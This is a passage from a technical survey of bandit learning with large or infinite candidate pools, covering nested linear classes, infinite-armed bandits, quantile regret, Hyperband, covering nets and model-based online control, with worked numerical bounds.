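The effect is similarly small for Exp4 on an infinite list. The earlier bound of 9,500 clicks for the ninth expert assumed the right learning rate, which depends on i\*. With C = 1 the bound is 12,300. Not knowing the required class size makes a large difference only when log-sizes are far above ln T. BEES cannot search classes that large anyway, because a policy at position 10⁴³ would never enter its pool.

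### Linear classes

The stochastic lower bound depends on a class in which detecting a good policy is as hard as finding it. Linear classes can be easier. In a linear class, the expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of d features of the visitor and the article, and each larger class adds features. A learner given the d necessary features in advance would have regret of about √(dT) for a finite number of actions.

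Foster and colleagues designed ModCB, an algorithm for this setting. It starts by running a variant of Exp4-IX on the smallest class. It takes a random action in a shrinking share of rounds and uses the results to estimate how much better a larger class would predict the losses. When the improvement is clear, it moves up to that class. Learning d weights takes on the order of d observations, but estimating the improvement takes only about √d. For d = 10,000 features, that is about 100 observations instead of 10,000, so the learner can find out that it needs a larger class well before it could have learned that class.

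ModCB's regret is of order T^(2/3) · d^(1/3), a form of bound that is impossible for general classes. Shrinking the share of random actions more slowly can give T^(3/4) + √(dT) instead, which matches the ideal rate of √(dT) once d is at least √T. Suppose d = 10 of 1,000 features matter and the game lasts T = 1,000,000 rounds. Leaving out constants, the regret is 3,200 at the ideal rate, 21,500 for ModCB, and 31,600 for a learner that uses all 1,000 features.

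The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- Contexts and losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution.
- One of the classes contains the true loss function.
- The number of actions is finite.
- The features vary in every direction, by at least a known amount γ. The bound grows as 1/γ³, so halving γ makes it eight times as large.

Assuming only that one of the classes contains the true loss function would not be enough, since Marinov and Zimmert's stochastic example also satisfies that assumption.

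Foster and colleagues tested ModCB in a simulation with two actions and 1,000 features, of which the first ten were enough. It had lower regret than LinUCB, a standard linear algorithm, running on all 1,000 features. On average it even beat a learner set to use ten, because it sometimes stayed with fewer features and found a nearly optimal policy sooner. But they doubted that ModCB was ready for practical use, because it takes a lot of computation and relies on a linear loss function.

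Marinov and Zimmert cite two 2020 papers, by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues and by Ashok Cutkosky and colleagues, with regret of about d√T for finite action sets. This is the trade-off at C = 1, with d as the measure of complexity, and it is lower than the first bound for ModCB when d is below T^(1/4), or about 32 for a million rounds. In 2021, Avishek Ghosh and colleagues reached regret of √(dT) plus a term that does not grow with T. That term is the square of the largest dimension divided by the 4.65th power of the smallest nonzero weight. For 1,000 features and a smallest weight of 0.1, it is about 4.5 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is useless until the game has lasted more rounds than that.

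Yinglun Zhu and Robert Nowak proved in 2021 that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can achieve √(dT) regret for all dimensions at once. Zhu's 2023 dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives algorithms that match the limits up to logarithmic factors. It also shows that a learner that only has to name the best action at the end can adapt to an unknown class with a modest loss of efficiency, because the rewards it misses while testing don't count against it.

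### A related result from 2026

The lower bound also answered a question about full information that Yoav Freund posed in 2016. Freund asked whether a learner could achieve regret of order √(V ln(1/ε)) against the best fraction ε of the experts, for every ε at once. Here V is the variance of the experts' losses under the learner's weights, summed over the rounds.

Such a bound would have solved the problem of nested classes. In the example with three actions, one could add copies of the safe policy until they made up half of the experts. The bound for ε = ½ would then cover the small class, and the bound for ε = 1/(2k) would cover the large one. Importance-weighted estimates are noisiest for policies with little weight, so V would stay small. No proper learner can do this well against both classes, so Freund's bound is impossible too.

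Freund and colleagues have now proved a bound close to the one he wanted by measuring the variance with different weights, which also count experts that the learner has stopped following. Luo (2026), in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, proves a similar bound for another algorithm. With the new weights, V is no longer small for importance-weighted estimates, so the same reduction gives no improvement for nested classes under bandit feedback. In October 2026, Luo and Zhang told Freund and colleagues of a proof that the learner's own weights cannot work even with ln N added to V.

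## Drawing candidates at random from an infinite pool

Ordered lists and nested classes help only if an engineer knows roughly where the good candidates are. Without that knowledge, a learner can draw candidates at random, and its regret then depends on how common the good ones are. Each new candidate's average reward is drawn from a distribution called the *reservoir*.

The model goes back to *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997). Each candidate is an arm that gives a reward of 0 or 1, with a fixed but unknown average. In every round the learner either draws a new arm or pulls one it already has, so it must decide how many arms to draw and how long to test each. One of the paper's examples is cancer research, where scientists have an abundant supply of molecules and can test them on one patient at a time.

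### How many arms to draw

Berry and colleagues worked mainly with a reservoir in which every average reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The simplest strategy they studied pulls an arm until it fails, then draws a new one. Over T rounds, this strategy fails in about 1/ln T of them, or 11% when T is 10,000. The failure rate is this high because the strategy discards an arm after one failure, even if the arm has already succeeded a thousand times.

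A better strategy starts the same way but commits to the first arm that succeeds √T times in a row. If none of the first √T arms does this, it goes back to the best of them. With T = 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, and the strategy fails in at most 2% of rounds on average.

The 2% comes from balancing two losses. Drawing m arms and dropping each at its first failure produces about m failures. The best of m arms from this reservoir has an average failure probability of 1/(m + 1), so playing it for the rest of the game adds about T/m failures. The total, m + T/m, is smallest at m = √T, where it equals 2√T, or 200. No strategy can do much better. Even if one pull of each arm were enough to reveal the best, half of those pulls would fail, and the total, m/2 + T/m, would be at least √(2T), or 141.

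These strategies rely on knowing the reservoir. Berry and colleagues compare them with a strategy by Herschkorn, Peköz and Ross that does not. It stays with the i-th arm until that arm fails i times in a row, and its long-run success rate approaches the best possible, whatever the reservoir. But over 500 rounds with the uniform reservoir, it succeeds only 79% of the time, compared with up to 92% for the strategies designed for that reservoir.

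### How the share of near-best arms sets the rate

Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, allowed any rewards between 0 and 1 and replaced the known reservoir with one number, β. If μ\* is the highest possible average, they assume that for small ε

the probability that a new arm's average is within ε of μ\* is of order ε^β.

The uniform reservoir has β = 1, because halving ε halves the share of arms within ε of the best. When β = 2, halving ε cuts that share to a quarter, so near-best arms are rarer when β is larger.

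Their algorithm draws m arms at the start and then runs a method based on upper confidence bounds on those arms alone. Its regret has two parts, as before:

- **The best arm drawn is not perfect.** Among m draws, the closest to μ\* is typically at the distance ε where ε^β is about 1/m, so it falls short by about m^(−1/β). Over T rounds this costs T · m^(−1/β).
- **Testing the others costs reward.** Ruling out an arm that is Δ worse takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls, each of which loses Δ, for a total of 1/Δ. If β is above 1, arms with a tiny Δ are rare enough that the average of 1/Δ is finite, so testing m arms costs on the order of m.

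Setting the two parts equal gives m = T^(β/(1+β)), and the regret is of the same order.

For β below 1, so many arms are nearly best that most of the regret comes from telling them apart. The average regret from testing an arm then grows like T^((1−β)/2). The learner should draw only about T^(β/2) arms, and its total regret is of order √T. The exception is a reservoir with μ\* = 1, where near-best arms almost always give a reward of 1. Their rewards therefore vary little, and the learner can rule out worse arms with little regret. The regret rate is then T^(β/(1+β)) for every β.

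For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

| β | Share of arms within 0.1 of the best, if it equals 0.1^β | Arms to draw | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, with μ\* below 1 | 32% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5, with μ\* = 1 | 32% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 63,000 | 63,000 |

Wang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have regret below order T^(β/(1+β)). To beat that rate, a learner would have to spend most rounds on an arm within about T^(−1/(1+β)) of the best. Finding one takes about T^(β/(1+β)) draws, and most of those arms add a constant amount to the regret the first time the learner pulls them. The lower bound matches the algorithm's regret bound, up to logarithmic factors, except when β < 1 and μ\* < 1, a case they left open.

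The learner needs to test each arm less than it would with a small pool, because if it abandons a good arm that gave low early rewards by chance, others nearly as good are available. Wang and colleagues could therefore replace a factor of ln T in the width of the confidence bounds with one of order ln ln T. They also gave a version for an unknown horizon, which draws a new arm whenever the number drawn so far falls below the number recommended for the current round.

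The structure of the pool sometimes determines β. Suppose each arm is a combination of d numerical settings, and the average reward falls with the square of the distance from the best combination. Then β = d/2 for random draws. With two settings β is 1, but with ten it is 5, and the regret over a million rounds is of order 100,000. Random search therefore becomes much less effective as the number of settings that matter grows.

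### Regret against a quantile

Some reservoirs have a best arm so rare that no learner will find it. A learner can instead aim to do as well as an arm at the edge of the best 1%, for example. The learner's shortfall against such an arm is its *quantile regret*.

The number of draws needed to find an arm in the best 1% depends on neither the size of the pool nor the shape of the reservoir. Each draw misses the best 1% with probability 0.99, so n draws all miss it with probability 0.99^n. The learner therefore has a 63% chance of finding such an arm within 100 draws, and a chance above 95% within 299. In general, about ln(1/δ)/q draws are enough to find an arm in the best fraction q with probability 1 − δ.

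"The best 1%" here means the best candidates that together make up 1% of the probability under the distribution the learner draws from. An infinite list has no uniform distribution, so the engineer has to choose some other distribution, for example by writing a program that generates random policies. If almost all the policies the program generates are bad, the best 1% may be bad too.

After drawing a good arm, the learner must still identify it. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Quantile Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, finding an arm within ε of the best fraction q with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of ln(1/q) · ln(1/δ)/(qε²) pulls on average. For the best 1%, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 138,000 pulls, ignoring constant factors.

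Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan (2018), in *Quantile-Regret Minimisation in Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, gave an algorithm that keeps quantile regret low during the game without information about the reservoir. In their experiments, it also had lower ordinary regret than several earlier methods when those methods were badly tuned, and often when they were well tuned.

Exponential weights has this kind of guarantee under full information. If a fraction ε of the N experts each earn at least G, the sum of the weights is at least εN · exp(ηG) at the end. The sum starts at N, so N cancels and ln(1/ε) replaces ln N in the bound. With T = 1,000,000 rounds, the regret against the best 1% is at most √((T/2) ln 100), or about 1,500, regardless of the pool's size.

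That calculation sets the learning rate for one chosen ε and a known T. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (Chernov and Vovk, 2010) gives an algorithm that requires neither. Its regret is at most 2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T for every ε and T at once. In the example, this bound is about 11,300. Both methods still need advice from every expert in the pool, a requirement that random draws avoid.

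### Random draws of experts

The 299-draw argument works even when rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, rather than having a fixed average for each arm as assumed so far, if the learner is choosing among experts and the adversary is oblivious. Such an adversary fixes all the rewards before the game, so if the experts' advice does not depend on the learner's choices, each expert's total reward is also fixed in advance. The best 1% of experts by total reward are then a fixed set, and 299 random draws are as likely as before to include one of them.

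The learner can therefore draw 299 experts and run Exp4.P on them for the whole game. With 95% probability the sample contains one of the best 1%, and Exp4.P does nearly as well as the best expert in the sample. For K = 10 actions and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the table compares the order of this regret with what the learner would have if it treated each expert as a separate arm:

| Target | Experts to draw, N | Shared actions, √(KT ln N) | Separate arms, √(NT) |
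|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 29 | 5,800 | 5,400 |
| Best 1% | 299 | 7,550 | 17,300 |
| Best 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,950 | 54,700 |
| Best 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,150 | 173,000 |

With shared actions, aiming for the best 0.1% instead of the best 1% raises regret by less than a fifth but requires ten times as much advice. With separate arms, the same change more than triples the regret.

The proven bound for Exp4.P is much larger than these orders because of its constants. With the uniform expert added and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 67,800 clicks over the million rounds. The bound can fail and the draws can miss, each with probability at most 5%, so the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 90%.

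An adaptive adversary could defeat this method by watching which experts the learner has drawn and then making their advice bad. Random draws also don't solve the original problem with infinite pools, that a good expert can be too well hidden to find. If only one expert in a million is good, the learner needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of drawing a good one.

### Several optimal arms

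The learner has to know, or guess, how common good arms are before it can choose the number of draws. De Heide, Cheshire and colleagues (2021), in *Bandits with many optimal arms*, studied this problem for a reservoir in which a share p\* of the arms are tied for best and all the others are at least Δ worse. They proved that regret must be at least of order ln T/(p\*Δ) in the worst case, and gave an algorithm within a factor of ln(1/Δ) of that bound.

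About 1/p\* draws are enough to find an optimal arm with a fixed probability, but regret would still grow in proportion to T in the runs that miss. The learner needs about (ln T)/p\* draws to make a miss rare enough, which is 1,380 arms for p\* = 0.01 and a million rounds. If testing each bad arm among them added the usual regret of (ln T)/Δ, total regret would be (ln T)²/(p\*Δ), or 191,000 for Δ = 0.1. The algorithm of de Heide and colleagues does better because a sample of that size usually contains about ln T optimal arms, or 14 here, so it can overlook some of them and test each arm less. For these values, the lower bound on regret is of order 13,800 and their upper bound is of order 31,800.

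Their algorithm needs to know p\*, or a lower bound on it, and they proved that no algorithm can achieve the same regret without this knowledge.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, extended these results to K arms of which exactly A are optimal, with no fixed gap. Here K counts arms, and every arm is a separate action. They showed that the best possible regret is of order

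((K − A)/√(KA)) · √T,

up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 arms and a million rounds it is about 31,600 with one optimal arm and 9,900 with ten. With 900 it is only 105, while earlier analyses of the same method gave 1,050. The method draws a random subset of arms and runs a standard bandit algorithm on it. The earlier analyses overlooked that when nearly all arms are optimal, a small subset often contains no bad arm, and regret is then zero.

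Regret in a single run can be higher than this low average. If the subset contains a bad arm, regret can be of order √T, or 1,000 in the example. Ji and colleagues proved that no algorithm with the best average regret can avoid such runs.

They also measured how much regret increases when the learner doesn't know A, the number of optimal arms. If a learner has nearly the best possible regret for A optimal arms, but only B are optimal, with B much smaller than A, its worst-case regret is about √(A/B) times what it could have been. With 1,000 arms and a million rounds, a learner tuned for 100 optimal arms can have regret of order 316,000 when only one is optimal, compared with 31,600 for a learner tuned for one. But when 100 arms are optimal, the learner tuned for one does much worse than it could, because its guarantee is still 31,600 instead of about 2,850.

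When A + B is at most K, the proof compares two pools. In the first, A arms earn ½ on average and the rest earn ½ − Δ, so a learner with low regret rarely pulls the rest. In the second, B of those rarely pulled arms earn ½ + Δ instead, but the learner pulls them too seldom to detect the difference and loses Δ in most rounds. The argument of de Heide and colleagues covers only this case, because the two groups of optimal arms must overlap when A + B exceeds K. Ji and colleagues found a different proof for the overlapping case.

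### Choosing one arm at the end

The learner largely no longer needs to know the reservoir if only its final choice counts. As with nested classes, the rewards it misses while testing are then ignored. De Heide and colleagues gave a second algorithm for this setting, which requires neither p\* nor Δ as input and picks an arm at the end. The probability that this arm is not optimal falls nearly exponentially in TΔ²p\*.

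A learner's *simple regret* is how far the arm it finally recommends falls short of the best possible arm. For reservoirs with exponent β, Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, showed that the best rate is the larger of T^(−1/2) and T^(−1/β), up to logarithms. With β = 2 and a million pulls, the simple regret is about 0.001. A learner that aims to maximize its total reward falls short by ten times as much per round, because it must stop drawing new arms earlier.

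Carpentier and Valko also proved that the learner can estimate β from the arms it draws, because their assumption links common arms to rare ones. If the share of arms within 0.1 of the best is four times the share within 0.05, then β is about 2, and the same pattern continues closer to the best. The reservoir of de Heide and colleagues has no such pattern, so the learner can't infer from the bad arms how many optimal ones there are.

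Pilliat (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, dropped all assumptions about the reservoir's shape and analyzed many kinds of reservoirs in one framework. It describes an arm by its rank, so that an arm of rank 0.01 is at the edge of the best 1%. Let g be the difference between the averages at ranks ρ and ν, where ρ is the better rank, and let ζ be the noise in a single reward. Finding an arm of rank ρ or better among arms of rank about ν takes on the order of

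(ν/ρ) · ζ²/g² pulls, and never fewer than 1/ρ.

Telling two such arms apart takes on the order of ζ²/g² pulls, and there are ν/ρ worse arms for each good one. For the best 1% among average arms, with a difference of 0.2 and noise of 0.5, the formula gives about 310 pulls, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Pilliat's algorithm, OSE, numbers the arms in the order it draws them. In round t it picks a random number Z between 1 and t, with small and large orders of magnitude equally likely. In round one million, for instance, Z has about a one-in-six chance of being between 1 and 10, and the same chance of being between 100,000 and a million. OSE pulls whichever of the first Z arms has the highest upper confidence bound, and it recommends the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. This divides its pulls between testing a few arms thoroughly and looking for new ones, without requiring advance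 knowledge of which is more useful.

The guarantee covers only the recommended arm, since de Heide and colleagues had ruled out the same guarantee for regret during the game. The proof also includes a factor of 2³⁰ times the fourth power of a logarithm, so at 95% confidence the guarantee is uninformative until after more than 10¹⁵ pulls. Pilliat accepted these large factors to keep the analysis simple. In simulations, a practical variant called PROSE had low simple regret and, in the long run, cumulative regret similar to that of a standard bandit algorithm.

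### Hyperband

Engineers face this problem when they tune a machine-learning model. Before training, they must choose values for *hyperparameters* such as the learning rate and the size of the network. Each combination is a candidate, and the reservoir depends on the ranges the engineers draw from. Fully training a model to evaluate one combination takes a lot of computation, so it is better to stop most runs early.

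Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds on an older method called *Successive Halving*. That method trains models briefly with many random combinations of hyperparameters, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. It doesn't specify how many combinations to start with, so Hyperband tries several numbers, each in a separate run called a *bracket*, and gives the brackets roughly equal budgets.

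Suppose one passes over the training data, or *epochs*, up to 16 times and discards about half the combinations at each step. The table shows how many combinations reach each stage:

| Bracket | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 5 |

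Hyperband tries 43 combinations here and stops 33 of them early. If training can resume where it paused, this takes 278 epochs, enough to train only 17 combinations in full. The chance that at least one combination is in the best 1% is 35% with 43 draws and 16% with 17. The extra draws help only if Hyperband doesn't stop the good combination too soon.

Whether a model that leads early in training also finishes ahead depends on the *learning curves*, which show how each model's error changes during training. Hyperband's analysis assumes that every curve approaches a final value and that the distance left to that value is within a bound that is the same for all curves and shrinks with training. The algorithm can run without the rate of shrinkage being known. If every model's error after 4 epochs is within 0.03 of its final value, a model whose error is more than 0.06 below another's at that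 point will also finish with the lower error. If the gap is smaller, their order may still change.

A combination with a low learning rate, for example, can improve slowly at first and still finish best. Bracket 1 might discard it after one epoch. Bracket 5 avoids this mistake by training every combination to the end, but it draws only five, so its chance of including one of the best 1% is about 5%.

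Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam (2018), in *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs*, report that the Hyperband bracket with the most candidates almost always worked best in practice. They proved that this bracket alone can match Hyperband's guarantee up to logarithmic factors when each test is an independent noisy measurement of a fixed average. It tests each of n candidates once, then repeatedly drops the worse half and doubles the number of tests per remaining candidate. With 16 candidates, this takes 64 tests.

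Dropping candidates that fail a single test improves the remaining group as a whole. Suppose the candidates' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each test gives 0 or 1. Among the candidates that pass one test, the mean of these averages is ⅔ instead of ½, and the share with an average above 0.9 rises from 10% to 19%. The method may lose any particular good candidate, but it is likely to keep others if it starts with enough of them.

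Aziz and colleagues illustrated the choice of sample size by using readers' votes to find the funniest of 3,795 entries in *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. A standard algorithm that considered only a few random captions quickly found a fairly good one, but could not improve on it because its sample contained nothing better. Their halving method managed this trade-off without a sample size chosen for the contest. The proof behind it requires repeated measurements of the same thing, such as votes on a caption. Successive points on a learning curve do not meet this requirement, so the proof does not show that Hyperband's slower brackets are unnecessary for tuning models.

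## Replacing an infinite policy class by a finite net

A learner that draws candidates at random doesn't use the similarities between them. If an engineer knows that policies with similar settings earn similar rewards, a finite set of well-spaced policies can replace an infinite class. Such a set is an *ε-net* if, for every policy in the class, it contains a policy whose expected reward is within ε of that policy's in every round. The size of the smallest ε-net is the *covering number* of the class.

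### The basic bound

Suppose a learner runs an algorithm for finite pools on the net. Over T rounds, the net policy closest to the best policy in the class earns at most εT less than that policy. The learner keeps up with the net policy except for its regret on the finite pool, so

regret against the class ≤ εT + regret against the net.

Suppose each policy on the news site has d settings between 0 and 1, and changing every setting by at most ε changes the expected reward by at most ε. A grid with 1/ε values per setting is then an ε-net of (1/ε)^d policies. With ε = 1/T, the first term is 1 and ln N is d ln T, so the expected regret of Exp4 is at most

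1 + √(2KTd ln T).

This choice of ε is convenient for proofs, but a coarser net often has a better bound. For ten articles, five settings and a million visitors, the bounds are:

| ε | Policies in the net | Loss from the net, εT | Regret of Exp4 on the net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁵ | 100,000 | 15,200 | 115,200 |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 21,500 | 31,500 |
| 0.001 | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 26,300 | 27,300 |
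| 0.000001 | 10³⁰ | 1 | 37,200 | 37,200 |

Regret is modest even for the largest nets, but storing 10¹⁵ weights is impractical unless the policies have structure that lets a computer combine them. The bounds also require the policies to choose from the same set of actions. If each policy were a separate arm, regret on the net would grow like √(NT) instead. The best ε would be about 0.14, and the total regret would be of order T^(6/7), or about 139,000.

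### Classes of finite VC dimension

Many policies do not change smoothly with their settings. For example, a site with two articles, A and B, might consider policies that show B to visitors older than some threshold and A to everyone else. Moving the threshold from 40 to 41 changes the recommendation for only a small fraction of visitors, but their rewards can change by a full click. So no finite net can approximate every policy's reward to within a small ε in every round.

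The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a useful measure of the size of such classes. With two actions, it is the largest number d of contexts on which the class can produce all 2^d possible patterns of recommendations. The threshold policies have d = 1, because they can recommend either article to one visitor, but no threshold gives B to a visitor aged 30 and A to a visitor aged 50. Sauer's lemma states that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d different patterns on n contexts, for n at least d. An infinite class of VC dimension d therefore behaves like a finite one on any finite set of visitors.

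Beygelzimer and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm called VE, for contexts and rewards that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It has three steps:

1. For the first τ rounds, the learner takes random actions and records the contexts.
2. It groups together all policies that give the same recommendations on those τ contexts, and keeps one policy from each group.
3. It runs Exp4.P on the policies it kept for the remaining rounds.

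The proof has to show that the policies in a group also agree about most later visitors. Two policies that disagree on n of the T contexts agree on all of a random sample of τ contexts with probability at most e^(−nτ/T). By Sauer's lemma, the class has at most (eT/d)^(2d) pairs of patterns to consider. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, any two policies in the same group therefore disagree in fewer than

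(T/τ) · (2d ln(eT/d) + ln(2/δ))

rounds of the whole game. The first τ contexts count as a random sample because independent draws from one distribution are equally likely to arrive in any order.

A longer first phase requires more random actions but makes the policies within each group more alike. The loss from random actions equals the loss from differences within a group when τ = √(T(2d ln(eT/d) + ln(2/δ))). For the threshold policies, a million visitors and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,770 rounds, after which at most 5,771 groups remain. The policy kept from the best policy's group gets at most about 5,770 fewer clicks than the best policy.

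With the regret of Exp4.P added, the total is at most

9√(2T(d ln(eT/d) + ln(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ, which is of order √(Td ln T). The constant 9 leaves enough room for the corrected constant of 7 in the bound for Exp4.P. In the example the bound is about 54,800 clicks, or 5.5% of the rounds. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* points out that supervised learning, which sees the right answer every time, has the same optimal rate for these classes. With two actions, bandit feedback therefore adds essentially nothing to the rate.

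The first phase uses only the contexts and ignores the rewards, so a site with a log of earlier visitors from the same distribution could form the groups before the game and skip the random actions. Computation is a harder problem, because VE needs a weight for each group, and Sauer's lemma allows up to 10¹⁹ groups for d = 5 and a million rounds. *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (2024) adapts the method to rules that assign treatments to people, and calls the first phase "coarsening".

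### Why the contexts must be random

Beygelzimer and colleagues note that simple examples rule out any such guarantee against an adaptive adversary. The threshold policies give one such example. Suppose each visitor has a number x between 0 and 1 instead of an age. The first visitor has x = ½, and a coin flip decides which article they would click. If it is B, only thresholds below ½ were right, and the next visitor has x = ¼. If it is A, only thresholds of ½ or more were right, and the next visitor has x = ¾. Each later visitor's x splits the remaining range of thresholds in half, and another coin flip decides which half is right.

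Any learner gets half of these visitors right on average, while some threshold gets all of them right, so the expected regret after a million rounds is 500,000. Full information would not help, because past coin flips give no evidence about the next one. The adversary does not have to react to the learner, since it can flip all the coins before the game.

VE fails here because the early visitors are unlike the later ones, so thresholds that agree on the first τ visitors disagree about the rest. In the terms of the first section, the threshold policies have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the splitting can go on forever. In practice, the splitting ends because the site stores x with finitely many digits. With 20 binary digits, the class has only about a million distinct thresholds, and Exp4.P can run on all of them whatever the order of the visitors.

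### Building the net during the game

Even if the losses are not random draws, the experts may fall into a few groups with similar losses. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (Cohen and Mannor, 2017) gives an algorithm that benefits from such groups without knowing them in advance. It requires full information, and losses lie between −1 and 1. Here N is the covering number of the losses that actually occur, which is the smallest number of experts such that every other expert's loss stays within ε of the loss of one of them in every round.

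The learner starts with a single expert and runs exponential weights on the experts it has collected. Whenever some expert's loss differs by more than 2ε from that of every collected expert, the learner adds that expert and restarts with equal weights. So any two collected experts have differed by more than 2ε in some round. They cannot both be within ε of the same member of the smallest net, so the learner collects at most N experts.

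The regret bound is Õ(εT + N + √(NT)), and each term has its own source:

- **εT** comes from following a collected expert instead of a similar one outside the collection.
- **N** comes from the rounds in which the learner discovers a new expert, since it can lose up to 2 in each.
- **√(NT)** comes from the restarts. If N phases each last T/N rounds, the regret in each is about √(T/N), and N times that is √(NT).

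For 20 groups, ε = 0.001 and a million rounds, the bound, including constants, is about 64,000. A learner that knew the groups in advance could run exponential weights on one expert from each group, and its bound would be about 7,900.

No algorithm can improve √(NT) to √(T ln N), because experts that have been identical so far can separate at any time. Suppose all experts start out identical and then split into two groups, whose losses are coin flips for T/N rounds. The group with the lower loss then splits in two, while the other stops splitting, and this repeats for about N phases. In each phase, the better group's loss is about √(T/N) below the average, and some experts are in the better group every time. The learner cannot predict which experts these are, so its total loss exceeds theirs by about √(NT). This construction needs about 2^N experts at the start, and if that number is exponential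 in T, regret grows in proportion to T.

Cohen and Mannor show that the worst-case regret grows with the number of experts even when each expert's loss changes only once during the game, although it would not if the losses were independent draws.

The best ε depends on losses the learner has not yet seen. Cohen and Mannor therefore run about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, with ε = 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and use exponential weights to choose among them. For a million rounds, this takes 20 copies and adds about 6,900 to the bound. Full information keeps this addition small, as it did for nested policy classes.

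### Scoring models instead of policies

In reinforcement learning, an action affects later rounds as well as the current reward. When a controller pushes a cart to balance a pendulum, for example, the push changes the position from which the next one starts. The learner cannot tell from its own run what another policy would have earned, because that policy would have led to different positions.

*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach, He and Jordan, 2025) avoids this problem by having the learner choose among models of the machine. A model predicts the next state from the current state x and the input u. The actual next state is the true model's prediction plus random noise, and the learner can never reset the machine. For each model, the engineer computes a policy that would work well if the model were correct. Regret is the learner's total loss minus T times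 the long-run average loss of the policy for the true model.

After each step, the learner adds to every model's score the quantity

|actual next state − predicted next state|² / (1 + |(x, u)|²/b²),

where b is a large constant that keeps the score bounded. One trajectory is enough to score every model, whichever policy produced it, because each model can predict the next state from the same recorded state and input. The score measures only the accuracy of the predictions. To judge a policy it has not tried, the learner relies on the model behind it.

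Every M steps, the learner draws a model with probability proportional to exp(−η · score) and follows that model's policy until the next draw. This is exponential weights with prediction errors as the losses.

### Why the learner adds noise to its inputs

Accurate predictions under one policy do not prove that a model is right. Suppose that, given state x and input u, one model predicts that the next state is x + u and another predicts 1.5x + 2u. Under the policy u = −0.5x, both predict 0.5x, so no amount of data from this policy can distinguish them. If the learner adds a random amount n to the input, the predictions become 0.5x + n and 0.5x + 2n, which differ by n, so the learner can find out which model is wrong.

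Muehlebach and colleagues call this added noise *excitation*. They assume that excitation with variance σ² makes every wrong model's predictions differ from the true model's by at least Δσ² in mean square over M steps, after the same scaling as in the score. A larger Δ makes the models easier for the learner to tell apart.

Excitation also disturbs the machine, so the learner reduces it over time. For m models, its variance in the j-th block of M steps is proportional to

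(1/Δ) · (2/j + (ln m)/j²).

The evidence against a wrong model grows with the sum of these variances. After n blocks, the sum of the terms in parentheses is at least 2 ln n + ln m, so each wrong model is drawn with probability at most 1/(mn²). The probability of drawing any wrong model is at most 1/n², or one in 10,000 after 100 blocks. If the variances shrank much faster than 1/j, the total evidence would stay finite and the learner might never settle on the true model. If they shrank more slowly, the noise would add more than ln T to the regret.

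This schedule requires a lower limit on Δ. The guarantee also assumes that one candidate is the true model, or at least closer to it than the others for every state and input.

### Finite, infinite and parametrized classes

With d_u as the number of input dimensions, the regret bounds are as follows, leaving out constants:

| Models | Regret |
|---|---|
| m models that differ from the true one by at least Δ | d_u(ln T + ln m)/Δ |
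| An infinite class with m(ε) models in its net | Tε² + d_u(ln T + ln m(ε))/ε² |
| A class with p parameters | √(d_u T(ln T + p)) |

For a finite class, regret grows only logarithmically with T because the learner soon stops choosing wrong models. Muehlebach and colleagues compare this with earlier methods that score only the policy in use. Those methods have regret of order m^(1/3) · T^(2/3), before counting the harm from policies that destabilize the machine.

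For an infinite class, the learner builds a net by repeatedly adding a model that is more than ε from every model already in it. The loss from the net is Tε² here instead of Tε, because a policy designed for a slightly wrong model is close to the best policy, and near a minimum the loss rises only with the square of the error. But similar models make similar predictions, so the learner needs more excitation to tell them apart, and the second term grows as 1/ε².

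The learner can avoid building a net by drawing the class's p parameters directly, with a density proportional to exp(−η · score). If the predictions are weighted sums of fixed features, this distribution is Gaussian and takes about p² operations per step to update. A linear machine with 20 state dimensions and 5 inputs has 500 parameters, which gives a bound of about 50√T, ignoring constants. The theorem also covers neural networks, although its proof requires p to be large enough, and sampling is much harder for them.

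In simulations of that linear machine, the finite version came close to the best steady performance in about 25 steps, and it scaled well from 10 to 10,000 models. In a test with a pendulum on a cart, none of the 500 candidate models was exactly right, but the learner still swung the pendulum up and balanced it. Its choice of model settled after about 100 steps, or two seconds.

### How the rate worsens with dimension

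The infinite case can include every model whose predictions change at no more than a fixed rate as the state and input change. With D state and input dimensions in total, ln m(ε) is of order (1/ε)^D. The second term of the bound is then of order 1/ε^(D+2), and the best ε is about T^(−1/(D+4)). This gives regret of order

T^((D+2)/(D+4)).

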